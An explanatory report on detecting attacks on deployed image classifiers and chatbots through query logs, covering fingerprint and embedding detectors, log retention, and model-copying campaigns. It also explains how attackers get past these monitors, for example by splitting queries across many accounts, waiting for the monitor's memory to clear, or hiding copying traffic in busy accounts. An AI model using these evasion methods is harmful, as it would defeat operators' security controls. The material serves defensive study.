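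Reviewing queries later, in batches, can reveal patterns that no single account shows. Khilar's monitor compares a week's queries across accounts. In the final test, it detected simple copying campaigns, each spread over 50 accounts, in 86 to 100 per cent of the weeks. Monitors that judged accounts separately had detected almost none in earlier tests. The campaigns were unusually easy to detect because the copying accounts made up at least 14 per cent of the accounts compared, far more than they would in a large service. The computation took about 0.2 seconds per week of traffic on one graphics processor, so nearly all the delay came from waiting for the week to end.

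Shorter batches are possible. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests windows of traffic that may mix many users' queries, and aims to detect copying before it is complete. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes a detector that reduces delay by checking many users' queries together, which takes less time than inspecting each user separately. An operator can also combine placements, for example by checking each account's recent pictures before answering and comparing all accounts every night. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends regular audits of interactions with customer-facing models, and these audits could use the same log.

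### Storage

Suppose the content filter's embeddings have 768 numbers of four bytes each. One embedding takes 3,072 bytes, so a million queries take about 3 GB a day, and 90 days take

$$768 \times 4 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 90 \approx 276 \text{ GB}$$

If the average picture is 200 KB, the pictures take 200 GB a day and 18 TB over 90 days, about 65 times as much as the embeddings. The more compact format that Chen and colleagues used, with 256 numbers of two bytes each, would reduce 90 days of embeddings to 46 GB. A Blacklight fingerprint of 50 hashes at 32 bytes each takes 1,600 bytes, or 1.6 GB for a day's queries.

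None of this is expensive to store. Chen and colleagues quoted $0.026 per gigabyte per month for Google's cloud storage in 2019. At that rate, the embeddings would cost about $7 a month and the pictures about $470. Searching the embeddings is harder, because comparing a new picture with all 90 million of them would take about 69 billion multiplications, and nearly 12 pictures arrive every second. An average account has only 4,500 embeddings after 90 days, so a search within the account takes about 3.5 million multiplications, which is easy to do before the model answers. Searches across all accounts need an index like the one in Blacklight, or can wait for the nightly batch.

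### Privacy and retention

Even the raw pictures are cheap to store, so privacy is a stronger reason than cost to delete them. *Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong, Hall and colleagues, 2019) recommends involving lawyers and privacy staff from the beginning of a model's life. Involving them early makes sense for logging, because an operator can't later recover a field it never recorded and may have to renegotiate contracts before adding one.

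How long to keep data depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who knows when the next query would raise an alarm and waits until the monitor's memory has cleared before sending it. Their best attack raised 97 alarms, so with a memory of 100 hours it would take 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If the monitor instead stored each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker could clear them by sending 10,000 irrelevant ones, and the whole attack would cost about $1,500. Li and colleagues cleared their stored fingerprints every day and estimated that the fastest attack they tested would need 1,092 days to avoid detection.

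These figures make short retention look safer than it is because they describe automated attacks that need many queries. If the operator deleted the content filter's records every midnight, the knife seller could upload one cropped photograph a day and finish his forty attempts in less than six weeks, and no two of them would ever be on record together. Detecting slow copying requires keeping records even longer. Khilar's monitor compares each week with the four before it and sets its threshold from eight earlier weeks, each of which is also compared with the four before it. Including the current week, that makes 13 weeks, or 91 days, so a 90-day limit would be a day too short. The operator could probably keep weekly summaries of each account and delete the individual embeddings, but then it could not recalculate old weeks with a better network.

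Storing embeddings instead of pictures protects users to some extent. An analyst who sees forty similar embeddings knows that somebody sent forty similar pictures, but not whether they showed a knife or a developer's test card. Embeddings are still not anonymous, because anyone with access to the network can compute the embedding of a known photograph and search for the account that sent it. Anyone who has the salt can run the same search on Blacklight's fingerprints. Li and colleagues suggested changing the salt at each reset so that nobody can compare new fingerprints with old ones. This improves users' privacy but prevents the operator from connecting probes across days.

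A compromise is to keep the embeddings for 90 days and the pictures only when a query sets off an alarm. If that happened to one query in 1,000, the pictures would take 18 GB over 90 days instead of 18 TB. Analysts could then see the pictures that set off alarms, but they would have none from a slow attack that stayed below the alarm threshold until the end.

The operator also has to decide who may read the log. With 90 days of pictures and scores, it contains 90 million labelled examples, which a rival could use to copy the filter. Analysts could work with account numbers and get a colleague's approval to see names or payment details. But they would then be slower to notice two accounts with the same payer, unless software made that comparison. To stop insiders from altering records, OWASP suggests signing each entry and having an outside service certify the time, so that whoever holds the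 signing key can't backdate an entry.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. Network security counts as a legitimate purpose if the processing is necessary and proportionate. OWASP notes that operators are expected to keep some records for several years under other European rules, so they may face a minimum retention period as well as a maximum. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports data capture for inference workloads* (2026) promotes recorded traffic for fine-tuning models as well as for audit trails. But an operator that told clients it kept their pictures for security would need a separate justification for training on them.

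The company that runs the content filter handles pictures on behalf of its client marketplaces, and the GDPR normally requires it to follow their instructions. Comparing pictures across marketplaces serves the company's own security, so its contracts probably need to permit it. Without permission, the company could monitor each marketplace separately but would miss an attacker who spread probes over several of them.

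Some clients, such as hospitals, may insist on a contract under which the operator retains nothing. The operator can still check each picture on its own before answering. Depending on the contract's wording, it may also be able to count an account's queries and refusals, or hold a few embeddings in memory for some minutes, which might be enough to catch a fast series of similar pictures. These measures would miss a slow series or a slow attempt to copy the model, and the operator would have no records to investigate after an incident. Attackers would prefer such a contract, so the operator has good reason to offer it only to clients whose identity it has checked.

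## Detecting attempts to find an input that fools the model

An attacker who has a copy of a model can calculate how to alter a picture so that the model misclassifies it. An attacker who sees only the model's outputs has to find such a change by trial and error. Because the output for one picture is a guide only to very similar pictures, this attacker tends to send long runs of nearly identical inputs.

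Suppose the content filter returns only "allow" or "block", without a score. A single label rarely shows whether a small change to a picture helped, so an attack called NES estimates the score by sending many slightly different copies of the picture and counting the labels. If 35 of 50 copies get "allow", the estimate is 0.7. With the usual settings, which Chen and colleagues describe, NES sends 50 copies around each of four points before it changes the picture. Each step therefore takes 200 queries, whose pictures would all look the same to a person. The step is also small, because the estimate is accurate only for very similar pictures, so the next 200 pictures look much like the last.

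The Boundary Attack, a typical decision-based attack, also moves in many small steps from an allowed picture to the banned one. Li and colleagues ran eight attacks, including both of these, on a classifier of ordinary photographs. On average, consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than two random benign pictures.

A monitor can look for this closeness without deciding whether any particular picture is malicious, a task at which earlier detectors had mostly failed.

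### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

Chen and colleagues believed that theirs was the first detector to use the history of queries against evasion. It keeps a separate history for each account and handles a new picture $x$ in five steps:

1. Compute the picture's embedding, $E(x)$.
2. Find the $k$ embeddings in the account's history that are nearest to it.
3. Average the distances to those $k$ embeddings.
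4. Raise an alarm if the average is below a threshold $\rho$.
5. After an alarm, clear the account's history. Otherwise, add the new embedding to it.

If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the nearest earlier pictures, the average is

$$\bar d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i) \rVert$$

and the alarm condition is $\bar d(x) < \rho$.

For a small example, let $k$ be 3 and $\rho$ be 1, and let each embedding have only two numbers. The knife seller sends four versions of his photograph, with a picture of a lamp among them:

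| Query | Picture | Embedding | Average distance to nearest three | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knife | (0, 0) | Too few earlier queries | No |
| 2 | Knife, altered | (0, 0.3) | Too few earlier queries | No |
| 3 | Lamp | (6, 8) | Too few earlier queries | No |
| 4 | Knife, altered | (0.4, 0) | (0.4 + 0.5 + 9.8) / 3 ≈ 3.6 | No |
| 5 | Knife, altered | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.4 | Yes |

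At query 4 the history holds only three pictures, so the average includes the distant lamp. By query 5 there are three knives to compare with, so the average no longer includes the lamp. The detector then clears the history and can't raise another alarm until query 9.

Chen and colleagues used $k = 50$. They wanted the highest threshold that kept false alarms rare, because a higher threshold forces an attacker to space queries further apart. With the false positive rate held at 0.1 per cent, this threshold rose steeply until $k$ reached about 50 and then levelled off. A larger $k$ would have slowed the search and delayed the first alarm for little benefit.

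Chen and colleagues set the threshold using CIFAR-10, a research collection of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. They treated its training pictures as queries arriving in random order and chose the value that would flag 0.1 per cent of them. Real customers' queries are less random, since a shop may upload the same lamp from six angles. The researchers accepted that a working service might need a lower rate than 0.1 per cent.

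In the test, each attack had to make the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 5 per cent of its range. After each alarm, the attack continued as if the attacker had opened a new account. Both attacks always succeeded eventually. NES took 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms, while the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and set off 288.

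Both alarm counts work out at one alarm per 51 queries, although the totals are very different. This is the detector's maximum rate, since it needs 50 stored queries before it can judge another. It recognised the attacks almost perfectly, but the model still answered about 50 of every 51 queries. Chen and colleagues intended the alarms to make attacks harder to sustain. If the attacker loses an account with each alarm, and each account requires a credit card or phone number, producing one altered picture takes 288 cards or numbers.

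This setting would not catch the knife seller, who needs only forty attempts. If he had his own account, the detector would never start checking it. If he uploaded through the marketplace, the average over fifty pictures would include unrelated ones, which would raise it. A smaller $k$ would help, but the operator would then have to lower the threshold to keep false alarms down.

### Matching fingerprints

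Li and colleagues thought accounts were too cheap for the price to matter. In their example, an attacker changed accounts after every alarm. Chen's detector caught six of 328 queries, and the answers to the other 322 were enough for the attack to succeed.

Blacklight, which Li and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, compares a fingerprint of each query with those of earlier queries from all users, and can refuse the query after a single match. To make the fingerprint of a picture, it rounds the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into bins 50 levels wide, hashes every run of 20 neighbouring values, and keeps the 50 largest hashes. A 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 pixel values, which produce 3,053 hashes.

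Hash values look random, so keeping the top 50 is equivalent to taking a random sample of the picture. If an attacker's change leaves 90 per cent of the runs intact, the fingerprints from before and after the change share about 45 hashes. Blacklight raises an alarm when two fingerprints share more than 25 hashes, which roughly means that more than half the picture is the same after rounding.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 pictures and larger photographs from ImageNet. They ran each of the eight attacks 500 or 1,000 times on each classifier, and Blacklight detected every run. It detected seven of the attacks after an average of two to eight queries and flagged at least 96 per cent of their queries. The Boundary Attack took 18 to 42 queries to detect, and on the smaller pictures Blacklight flagged only 64 per cent of its queries.

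When Blacklight refused every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It made a large difference on CIFAR-10, where the same attacks had succeeded in 89 to 100 per cent of runs without it, some after about a thousand queries. Some of the other results are weaker evidence that Blacklight works. For example, one version of NES succeeded in only 1 per cent of runs against the undefended digit classifier, so Blacklight had little to prevent.

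### A shorter memory

Eykholt and colleagues tested Blacklight, with a memory of 50 queries, against the Square attack. It caught 76 of 100 attacks on the ordinary classifier and 87 on the hardened one. They also tried two simpler detectors. A locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar pictures the same code, caught 83 and 92, and a direct comparison of pixel values caught 66 and 76. All three detectors were useful, but the locality-sensitive hash caught more attacks than Blacklight's more elaborate fingerprint.

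Blacklight's results here are well below the 100 per cent that Li and colleagues reported. The attacker's goal was different, as Li and colleagues required a particular wrong label, which usually took thousands of queries, whereas Eykholt and colleagues ended a trial at any wrong label. The short memory is probably not the main reason for the lower results, because the attacks that got past Blacklight on the ordinary classifier needed only about 12 queries on average.

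The content filter has only two labels, so any mistake it makes about a knife is the one the seller wants. Its operator should probably expect results closer to those of Eykholt and colleagues. A classifier with hundreds of labels might do better if the attacker needs a specific one.

### Speed, memory and kinds of data

Li and colleagues timed both detectors on the same desktop computer with 32-by-32-pixel images. They combined every user's queries into one history for Chen's detector, which normally searches each account's history separately.

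| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues (Blacklight) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for each query | Embedding of 256 numbers | 50 hashes |
| Storage for a million queries | About 0.5 GB | About 2 GB |
| Time per query with a million stored | 12 seconds | 4 to 8 milliseconds |
| Earliest possible alarm | 51st query | 2nd query |
| Normal scope | One account | All accounts |

The classifier took 50 milliseconds per picture, so Blacklight added 8 to 16 per cent to that time and Chen's detector added 24,000 per cent. That comparison is harsh on Chen's detector because its search time grows in proportion to the number of stored queries, and an account with 10,000 would need about 0.12 seconds. An index of embeddings would reduce the time further but might miss some neighbours.

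The time Blacklight takes depends mainly on the size of the picture, because hashing takes up 99 per cent of it. A version that ran on a graphics processor was 20 times faster, taking 0.4 milliseconds for a small picture and 20 milliseconds for an ImageNet photograph. At the same ratio, the photograph would take about 400 milliseconds without the graphics processor. The content filter's operator might reduce this time by fingerprinting the picture after the API has shrunk it.

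Both methods can in principle work on other kinds of data. Chen's needs a new embedding network for each kind, and Blacklight needs a sensible way to turn the input into a long row of numbers. For text, Li and colleagues replaced each word with its embedding and hashed short sequences from the result. They tested this on film reviews against three attacks that normally averaged between 537 and 4,642 queries. It detected every attack run at about the second query, with a false positive rate of 0.49 per cent. They described it as an initial design. Film reviews are fairly long, whereas short chat messages would give a filter less to hash, and innocent users often send the same few words.

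Malware detection seems a natural use for fingerprints of this kind, which security researchers had used to match malicious files and copied code before Blacklight applied them to images. An attacker who keeps making small changes to one file would leave most of its contents intact. But successive versions of a legitimate program also share most of their contents, so a detector would have to avoid flagging software companies that scan every release. If customers send only a list of calculated features, as in Kaspersky's exercise, the operator has no file to fingerprint.

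Blacklight works badly on rows of figures, such as loan applications. A row of 20 numbers contains only one run of 20, so its fingerprint would be a single hash, and moving one field into another bin would break the match. The distance method suits these rows better, if the lender scales the columns so that a £1,000 difference in income doesn't outweigh a ten-year difference in age. This would be much like Hall's count of similar recent records. However, honest applicants may easily have nearly the same age, income and address history, whereas photographs from different honest users almost never have nearly the same pixels, so the lender would probably need other evidence, such as a shared device, before treating similar rows as probes.

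### Reprogramming

Some attackers want free computing rather than a wrong answer. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker makes somebody else's model do a different job. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reprogrammed classifiers trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object so that they sorted medical pictures.

The attacker first assigns several object labels to each diagnosis. In one example, "goldfish", "tiger shark" and four other fish stand for one type of skin lesion. The attacker then puts each medical picture in the middle of a larger image and adjusts the surrounding frame of pixels until the classifier outputs a label assigned to the correct diagnosis. This is harder than ordinary evasion because a single frame has to work for every medical picture. With the finished frames, the classifier's labels matched the correct diagnosis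 for 77 to 80 per cent of test pictures.

An outsider has to work out the frame from the model's answers, by sending the same medical pictures with slightly different frames. Zheng and colleagues applied Chen's detector, with $k = 50$ and the threshold again set for a 0.1 per cent false positive rate. They measured its success as a share of the alarms it could possibly have raised. For $D$ alarms in $Q$ queries, this is

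$$\sigma^* = \frac{(k+1)\,D}{Q}$$

In one test the attacker sent 110,400 queries, enough to trigger at most 2,164 alarms, and the detector raised 1,810, or 84 per cent. Across all the tests it raised between 83 and 97 per cent of the possible alarms. This is encouraging because the embedding network was only about 63 per cent accurate at judging whether two pictures showed the same kind of object. Recognising near-copies is presumably easier.

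When an attacker prepared most of the frame on a similar model and used the target only for the final adjustments, the detector raised 68 to 89 per cent of the possible alarms. Those percentages understate the attacker's gain, because the detector had far fewer queries to catch. With the skin pictures, the number of alarms fell from 779–980 to 73–148, and the attacker would lose correspondingly fewer accounts.

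Zheng and colleagues gave the detector unlimited memory and did not test it against attackers who knew about it. Reprogramming also mainly threatens services with many labels; an attacker who reprogrammed the content filter would get only a yes-or-no classifier.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

An operator can always catch more attacks by lowering the level of similarity at which pictures are flagged, but innocent pictures can also be that similar to each other. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) tried to describe this trade-off mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

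Their simplest model is easiest to follow when each picture is a single number. Honest pictures lie close to whole numbers, with a different whole number for each. The detector rounds every query to the nearest whole number and flags any query that rounds to the same number as an earlier one. The attacker takes a picture and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\beta$. If $F$ is the false positive rate, the detection rate $D$ satisfies

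$$D \le 1 - 2\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right)\right)(1 - F)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The factor in front of $(1-F)$ is the chance that the noise moves a number more than half a unit, which takes it out of its rounding bin if it started in the middle.

With $F$ at 0.1 per cent and $\beta$ at 0.5, the detector can catch at most 68 per cent of the noisy queries. If the attacker doubles $\beta$ to 1, the limit falls to 38 per cent. Accepting false alarms on 10 per cent of honest queries would then raise the limit only to 44 per cent.

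Real pictures have thousands of pixel values, and for $d$ values Hooda and colleagues raise the noise factor to the power $d$. This makes the factor almost zero and the limit almost 100 per cent, so the formula rules out hardly anything. Their second theorem covers a wider class of detectors. It can be written as

$$D \le P\left(\lVert \delta \rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L} \cdot \frac{M}{1-F}\right)$$

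Here $\delta$ is the attacker's noise, $M$ is the average distance between pictures from honest users, and $K_U$ and $K_L$ are the largest and smallest factors by which the detector's summary stretches distances. Attackers' changes are normally far smaller than the distance between two unrelated photographs, so this limit is also close to 100 per cent in practice. The theorems show what the trade-off depends on but give little idea of its size.

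Hooda and colleagues tested two detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, on a million pictures from each of two collections. PIHA summarises a picture's colours and texture. Any threshold that caught more noisy queries also raised more false alarms, and this trade-off got worse as the noise increased. PIHA did better than Blacklight, but on ImageNet photographs both did badly when the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.01.

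Li and colleagues found the same trade-off on CIFAR-10 when they let attackers change pictures by three times the usual amount. Blacklight then caught 55 per cent of runs of one attack. Reducing the required number of matching hashes from 25 to 15 raised that to 80 per cent, but also raised the false positive rate from almost nothing to 0.74 per cent. They made only 20 runs at each setting, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

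### Innocent repetition

A detector that looks for similar queries will flag honest customers who send similar pictures. Li and colleagues collected about 550,000 frames from videos of celebrities, and Blacklight wrongly flagged 1.74 per cent of them. In a more ordinary test, they downloaded 80,000 photographs from Flickr for each of 20 search words. The false positive rate averaged 0.37 per cent, ranging from 0.03 per cent for "fly" to 1.01 per cent for "snail". At the average rate, the content filter would raise 3,700 false alarms a day.

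They had removed exact duplicates before both tests. The content filter's operator could exempt duplicates fairly safely, because an attacker normally learns nothing from sending an identical file again. The exemption wouldn't cover a customer's test program that checks how the filter handles 50 sizes of one picture. Those queries would look very much like an attack, and the operator might do better to offer developers a separate test account.

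Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches when they ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, nearly 118,000 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 spoken commands. The landmark result is the most reassuring, because tourists often photograph the same building from the same spot. But research datasets contain few of the resized copies and bursts of phone photographs that a commercial service receives, so an operator should measure the false-match rate on its own traffic.

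Innocent repetition causes more false alarms when the summary tolerates larger changes. A common method for recognising edited copies of a picture, tested by Li and colleagues, falsely flagged over 10 per cent of the Flickr photographs and 67 per cent of the video frames. The operator who wants to catch the knife seller's cropped pictures needs some of that tolerance, and would have to compare inputs only within a single user or account to keep the number of alarms manageable.

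### Short attacks and divided ones

An attack that needs fewer queries leaves less to detect. Eykholt and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the model, who needed about seven queries on average to fool the ordinary classifier. Blacklight caught 59 of 100 such attacks on that classifier and 93 of 100 on the hardened one, where the attacker needed about 21 queries.

A model's query history cannot reveal an attack prepared entirely elsewhere, so Chen and colleagues proposed combining their detector with a model trained on altered pictures from several other models. This training cut the success rate of one type of prepared attack from 74 to 14 per cent. It also raised the classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent, which is more than many businesses would accept.

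Some attackers don't need to alter a picture. Chen and colleagues pointed out that their classifier was wrong about 8 per cent of the time, so an attacker who wanted any mistake would find one after about 13 unrelated pictures. If the content filter missed knives at that rate, a seller with a large stock could photograph 13 different knives and keep whichever photograph passed, and the pictures would be no more alike than those of an honest shop.

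An attacker can evade a detector that keeps a separate history for each account by spreading queries across enough accounts that none sets off an alarm. Against Chen's detector, an attacker using the Boundary Attack would need about 295 accounts sending 50 queries each, slightly more than the 288 accounts they would lose by ignoring the alarms. Whether that deters attackers depends on what an account costs. Blacklight can match queries from different accounts if the operator has kept the fingerprints and is allowed to compare them across clients.

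Adaptive attackers have defeated published detectors of this kind, so a monitor that performs well against standard attacks may still fail against someone who knows it is there.

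## Detecting attempts to copy the model

A detector that looks for near-identical queries will miss most of the queries a rival sends to copy the content filter. The copy has to judge every kind of picture that people upload, so the rival would learn little from forty versions of one knife photograph and needs the filter's answers to a wide range of pictures.

### How answers become training data

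To make the copy, the rival sends unlabelled pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to the filter $f$ and trains a new model $g$ to agree with its answers. Training searches for the $g$ that makes this average as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g(x_i), f(x_i)\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the copy's answer is from the filter's. This is ordinary training, except that the labels come from the filter, so the copy also learns the filter's mistakes. Scores make the process faster. Scores of 0.79 and 0.02 both mean "allow", but the rival can also see from the first that the picture came close to the cut-off.

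Research on this kind of copying goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), in which Tramèr and colleagues showed that an outsider could closely approximate a model just by querying it. With very simple models, the copy can even be exact. Suppose a lender uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant $b$ and converts the total into a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Anyone who sees the score can reverse the conversion:

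$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Each query gives one linear equation in $d + 1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and the constant. If the model has 20 inputs, 21 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. NIST's taxonomy treats exact extraction as impossible, which is right for large models but not for this one. A monitor would have almost no time to notice 21 queries, so the lender would do better to round the scores or withhold them.

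Copying an image classifier takes far more queries. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) gave simulated attackers up to 100,000 queries each. The best copy of a traffic-sign classifier labelled 94 per cent of test signs correctly. The content filter's accounts average 50 queries a day each, so one account would need more than five years to send 100,000. Two hundred accounts could send them in ten days at that rate and would make up 1 per cent of the filter's traffic.

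The images an attacker sends to copy a classifier depend on which images are available. Pal and colleagues describe attackers who send random pixels, many slightly altered versions of a few genuine traffic signs, or unrelated photographs from the web. The altered signs form small clusters, as evasion queries do, but the attacker needs clusters for every kind of sign. The unrelated photographs spread out completely, and they produced the best copies of two of the three classifiers tested. Even for a photograph of a dog, the traffic-sign classifier returns a probability for each of its 43 signs, and those probabilities show the attacker how it would treat shapes and colours it was not trained on.

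An honest customer, such as a marketplace, also sends varied pictures, so detectors need a signal other than variety to tell copiers from customers.

### Estimating how much a user has learned

One approach is to estimate how good a copy of the model a user could already build. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2018) proposes a monitor that tracks each user's queries and the answers they receive, and warns the model's owner as the user's knowledge of the model grows. The paper offers two measures of that knowledge, which also work for groups of users who may be colluding.

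The simpler measure is how much of the input space an account's queries cover. Suppose a lender divides applicants into 100 cells, using ten age bands and ten income bands. A mortgage adviser whose clients are mostly couples in their thirties might fill 25 cells in a year, while someone copying the model would try to fill all of them. If two accounts have filled 50 cells each, neither looks alarming alone, but the lender can combine their queries and check whether together they fill all 100.

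The other measure is information gain, a standard quantity in the theory of decision trees. It is the fall in uncertainty about an answer once somebody knows which group the input belongs to:

$$H(Y) - \sum_j p_j\, H(Y \mid \text{group } j)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and $p_j$ is the share of inputs in group $j$. If the lender approves half of all applications, someone who knows nothing about the model has one bit of uncertainty about each decision. Suppose a user's queries have revealed that the lender approves 90 per cent of applicants in the richer half and 10 per cent in the poorer half. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits per decision, so the user has gained about 0.53 of the one bit available.

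Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on decision trees and neural networks, using open datasets and the commercial service BigML, and reported that it needs little computing power. Pal and colleagues later wrote that it applies only to decision trees and cannot be extended to neural networks. This claim seems too strong because the original tests included neural networks, though the method does suit trees better.

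A more basic weakness is that the monitor estimates what a user could have learned but cannot detect whether the user was trying to learn it. For example, a price-comparison website that forwards applicants of every age and income would fill the lender's grid within days. The measure is probably most useful for ranking accounts, so that staff first examine the ones that could do the most damage.

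### Unnatural spacing and near-copies

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, relies on the distances between a user's queries. The distances between natural inputs and their nearest neighbours tend to form a rough bell curve, but those between queries generated by a program usually don't. For example, an attacker who makes 19 altered versions of each of 50 pictures will produce about 950 very short distances and 50 long ones, so a chart of the distances has two humps. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances depart too far from the bell curve.

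According to Pal and colleagues, this test works only against attackers who make their queries by altering or blending genuine examples. It misses attackers who use photographs from the web, because these are natural pictures with natural spacing. Pal and colleagues, who helped invent one such attack, consider these attacks the most powerful. An attacker who knew about the test could also add queries at intermediate distances until the two humps merged, but would have to pay for the extra queries.

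SEAT (Zhang et al., 2021) is closer to the evasion detectors. It uses a neural network to detect altered versions of the same picture, and the operator closes any account that sends too many of them. As with Chen's detector, the protection depends on the cost of a new account. SEAT also has a weakness similar to PRADA's, in that it can miss an attacker who sends a large collection of unrelated photographs, since few of them are near-copies.

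### Comparing queries with the training data

Pal and colleagues designed VarDetect to also catch the web photographs. It measures how far a user's recent queries lie from the model's training data.

It first compresses each picture to 32 numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that places similar inputs close together. The developers train this network on the model's training pictures and on copies of them spoiled with random noise. They push the clean pictures towards 0 on all 32 numbers and the spoiled ones towards 5. The operator needs no examples of real attacks, which few operators have.

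VarDetect then keeps each user's latest 100 queries and computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\phi(a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\phi(b) \right\rVert$$

$A$ contains the compressed training pictures and $B$ the user's compressed queries. The function $\phi$ transforms each point so that the averages reflect the whole shape of a set and not only its centre. Without it, a set of equal numbers of −1s and 1s would have the same average as a set of zeros. If the user's pictures resemble the training data, the distance is close to zero. An alarm goes off when the distance exceeds a threshold. Pal and colleagues judge 100 queries together because honest users occasionally send strange pictures, and an alarm for each one would overwhelm the security team.

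The tests of VarDetect used classifiers of clothing, German traffic signs and house numbers. Simulated honest users sent either pictures like those in the training data or pictures of related things the model had never learned, such as other traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect let both kinds of honest user through and caught all three kinds of attacker on all three classifiers. At 1.0, it missed attackers who sent web photographs to the sign and house-number classifiers. At 0.25, it flagged honest users who sent unfamiliar signs or clothes, but not those who sent unfamiliar house numbers.

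Good thresholds existed, but the range of them was narrow. Pal and colleagues recorded only whether each type of traffic caused an alarm, so their tests don't give a false positive rate. The tests also covered just two kinds of honest customer, and a service with 20,000 accounts has many more.

In a second experiment, VarDetect blocked attackers as soon as they crossed the threshold. The table shows the accuracy of the copies, in per cent, without and with the blocking:

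| Material the attacker sent | Clothing | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 25 → 8 | 69 → 5 | 51 → 15 |
| Altered genuine pictures | 85 → 76 | 90 → 54 | 71 → 41 |
| Unrelated web photographs | 81 → 12 | 94 → 7 | 93 → 16 |

Blocking made the copies from web photographs little better than guessing at random among the ten kinds of clothing, which would be right 10 per cent of the time. It was much less effective against attackers who started with genuine pictures, probably because a few relevant examples are enough to train a tolerable clothing classifier.

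An inaccurate copy can still help an attacker evade the original model. Pal and colleagues used the copies to design altered pictures and tried them on the original. Pictures designed with the clothing copy that had 12 per cent accuracy fooled the original 56 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the copy made without blocking. Some may have succeeded by luck, since any alteration can confuse a small classifier. Even so, a copier whose account is closed early may still have gained something useful.

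Pal and colleagues also tested attackers who hid their queries among innocent ones. A threshold of 0.25 caught all three kinds of attacker when 15 per cent of the queries on the clothing classifier were hostile, but none when only 5 per cent were. At the lower rate, an attacker who needed 100,000 useful queries would have to send 1.9 million innocent ones as well. An attacker inside a busy account can avoid this because other people supply the innocent queries. If a copier uploads pictures through the marketplace and accounts for less than 5 per cent of its traffic, a monitor that identifies traffic only by the marketplace's key would probably miss the copier.

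An attacker with many accounts doesn't need innocent queries to avoid detection. VarDetect starts checking a user only after 100 queries, so 1,000 accounts could send 100 each and collect 100,000 answers without being checked.

VarDetect would also work less well for the content filter. It caught web photographs because they look nothing like traffic signs or house numbers, but the filter's honest customers upload photographs of all kinds of things, so a rival's stock photographs would closely resemble theirs. The method is much better suited to a model with a narrow job, such as reading X-rays.

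### The campaigns against chatbots

The largest reported copying campaigns have targeted generative models, whose developers call the technique distillation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains that a copier can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. For example, someone who wants only a chatbot's programming ability can send only programming prompts. The traffic therefore covers a narrower range of inputs than the traffic needed to copy a classifier.

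In February 2026 the US company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of trying to copy them on a large scale. Anthropic's own figures, published in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), are over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

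The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy customer might send in a few weeks, so volume alone would have identified few of them. Anthropic reported that the accounts it linked to DeepSeek had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, as if somebody were dividing a workload among them. It also used network addresses and the technical details attached to requests. In Moonshot's case, those details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts were of several types, which made the coordination harder to detect.

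Much of the traffic came through resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought it from proxy services that run large networks of accounts and replace any account that gets banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying queries with requests from unrelated customers. Pal and colleagues had simulated almost the same tactic five years earlier by hiding hostile queries among innocent ones.

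Anthropic also published a prompt similar to those it had seen, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Many legitimate businesses might write the same prompt, so the company treats it as suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, explains why single requests reveal little about whether someone is copying a model. A copier may ask the model to solve a hard problem step by step, criticise a chain of reasoning, or grade an answer and explain the grade. Students, teachers and software developers make the same requests. Researchers also routinely use one language model to grade another and want it to explain its grades. The Forum says that every method it lists has innocent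 uses, so it considers detection a significant technical challenge. Copiers differ from other users in what they do with the answers afterwards, which the operator can't see.

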